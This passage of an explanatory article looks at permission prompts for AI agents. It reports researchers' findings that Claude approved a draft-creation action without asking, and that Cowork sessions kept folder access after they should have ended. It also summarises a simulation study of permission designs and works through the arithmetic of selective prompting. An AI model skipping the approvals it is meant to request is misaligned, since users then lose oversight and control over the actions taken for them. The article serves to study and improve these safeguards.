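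The researchers reproduced Claude's unannounced approvals at least three times in June and July 2026, and the browser's log showed Claude marking the request to create a draft as needing no approval. Users could avoid this only by blocking the tool. Michael and Roesner reported the behaviour to Anthropic on July 2, and Anthropic has since begun to introduce the "Always ask" setting.

The problem with Cowork undermines the idea of permission for one task. Users who thought they had given the agent access to a folder for an afternoon had given it access for as long as the session existed. A new session correctly started without the old session's permissions, but the old session stayed in the app's history and, if reopened, could still read or delete files in the folder. As far as the researchers could tell, the only remedies were the operating system's own controls or uninstalling the app.

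Michael and Roesner could see only how these products behaved, not how they worked inside.

### No single best design

Surveys can compare what permission designs are meant to do, but not how well they work. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built software to run different designs on the same tasks. They tested six designs in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the prompts. No design was best in every situation. Users' answers could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could make the decisions easier, but designers had to allow for users who get tired of answering.

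The paper's example of an email agent shows why users' answers matter. Someone emails the agent, asking it to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell which. Limiting the agent's tools or folders wouldn't settle this, because forwarding such details is a normal part of managing an inbox.

Yan cites another result from the same simulations, in which a design turned one decision into a broader rule that did not always suit later cases. Any system that reuses approvals runs this risk, including ConLeash, though it does ask the user how broadly each approval should apply.

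Using simulated users allowed Brigham and colleagues to repeat each test under the same conditions, which would be difficult with people. But a program that imitates a tired user becomes careless only in the ways its designers expected. This limitation matters for the finding about less demanding decisions, because a simulated user doesn't find any decision demanding, but it probably has little effect on the finding that no design is always best.

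### When asking less often catches more

All these designs still use some permission prompts, and their supporters expect people to answer a few prompts more carefully than many. The extra care makes up for the missing prompts only if it stops at least as many harmful actions as those prompts would have stopped.

Suppose a filter decides which actions the user sees. Let r be the share of dangerous actions that it passes to the user. Let f be the share of those that the user refuses when there are few prompts, and m the share the user refuses when the system asks about everything. Asking about everything stops m of the dangerous actions. Selective asking stops r × f, so it does better when

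r × f > m, or r > m / f

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With these rates as f and m, r must exceed 0.05 / 0.17, or about 29%, so a filter could hide seven in ten dangerous actions from the user and still stop slightly more of them than asking about everything would.

| Out of 100 dangerous actions | User sees | User refuses | User approves | User never sees |
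|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 100 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Filter passes 30% | 30 | 5.1 | 24.9 | 70 |
| Filter passes 50% | 50 | 8.5 | 41.5 | 50 |
| Filter passes 90% | 90 | 15.3 | 74.7 | 10 |

The result depends above all on assuming that the number of prompts causes the difference between 17% and 5%. Anthropic's figures don't show this, because the late answers may come mostly from people who approve quickly anyway. Showing those people fewer prompts wouldn't make them careful. If the number of prompts had no effect at all, f would equal m, and a filter that hid anything dangerous could only make things worse.

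The 5% figure also covers only the later part of a long session. Across the whole experiment, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If m is 13.6%, r must exceed 0.136 / 0.17, or 80%, which is much harder for a filter to reach. The 29% threshold therefore applies to people who work through prompts for hours, and someone who sees 20 prompts a day has less to gain.

The formula also assumes that the actions the filter shows users are as easy to recognise as the ones it hides. A filter might show users the obvious dangers and miss the subtle ones, which would raise f. Or it might handle the obvious ones itself and leave users with the hardest cases. Most of the requests a good filter removed would be harmless, so a larger share of the remaining prompts would deserve a refusal, and people might take them more seriously.

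Yan's experiment is a rough check. His filter showed users every case of overreach, so r was 100%, but people who saw fewer prompts blocked 53.9% of the overreach, while those who saw every prompt blocked 59.6%. On those figures, r would have to exceed 111% for filtering to help, so no filter could have done better than showing every prompt. However, the session was short and the gap may be due to chance.

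What happens to the actions the user never sees matters more than any of this. If the filter lets them run, the table's last column counts as harm. When the filter shows the user half of the dangerous actions and lets the rest run, selective asking stops 8.5 in 100, which is better than five but still very poor. If the filter blocks the rest instead, the total rises to 58.5. Blocking accounts for 50 of those, and the user's extra attention adds very little.

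Narrower access protects people in the same way, by making some actions impossible. Suppose a limit blocks 60 of 100 dangerous actions, and the other 40 produce few enough prompts that the user refuses 17% of them. The limit and the user's refusals together stop about 67 actions. If a filter instead let the same 60 run without a prompt, only about seven would be stopped. A limit could prevent an email agent from sending anything to a new address or from permanently deleting messages. Unwanted reading is harder to prevent this way, because an agent allowed to search the whole mailbox can open the wrong message without crossing any limit.
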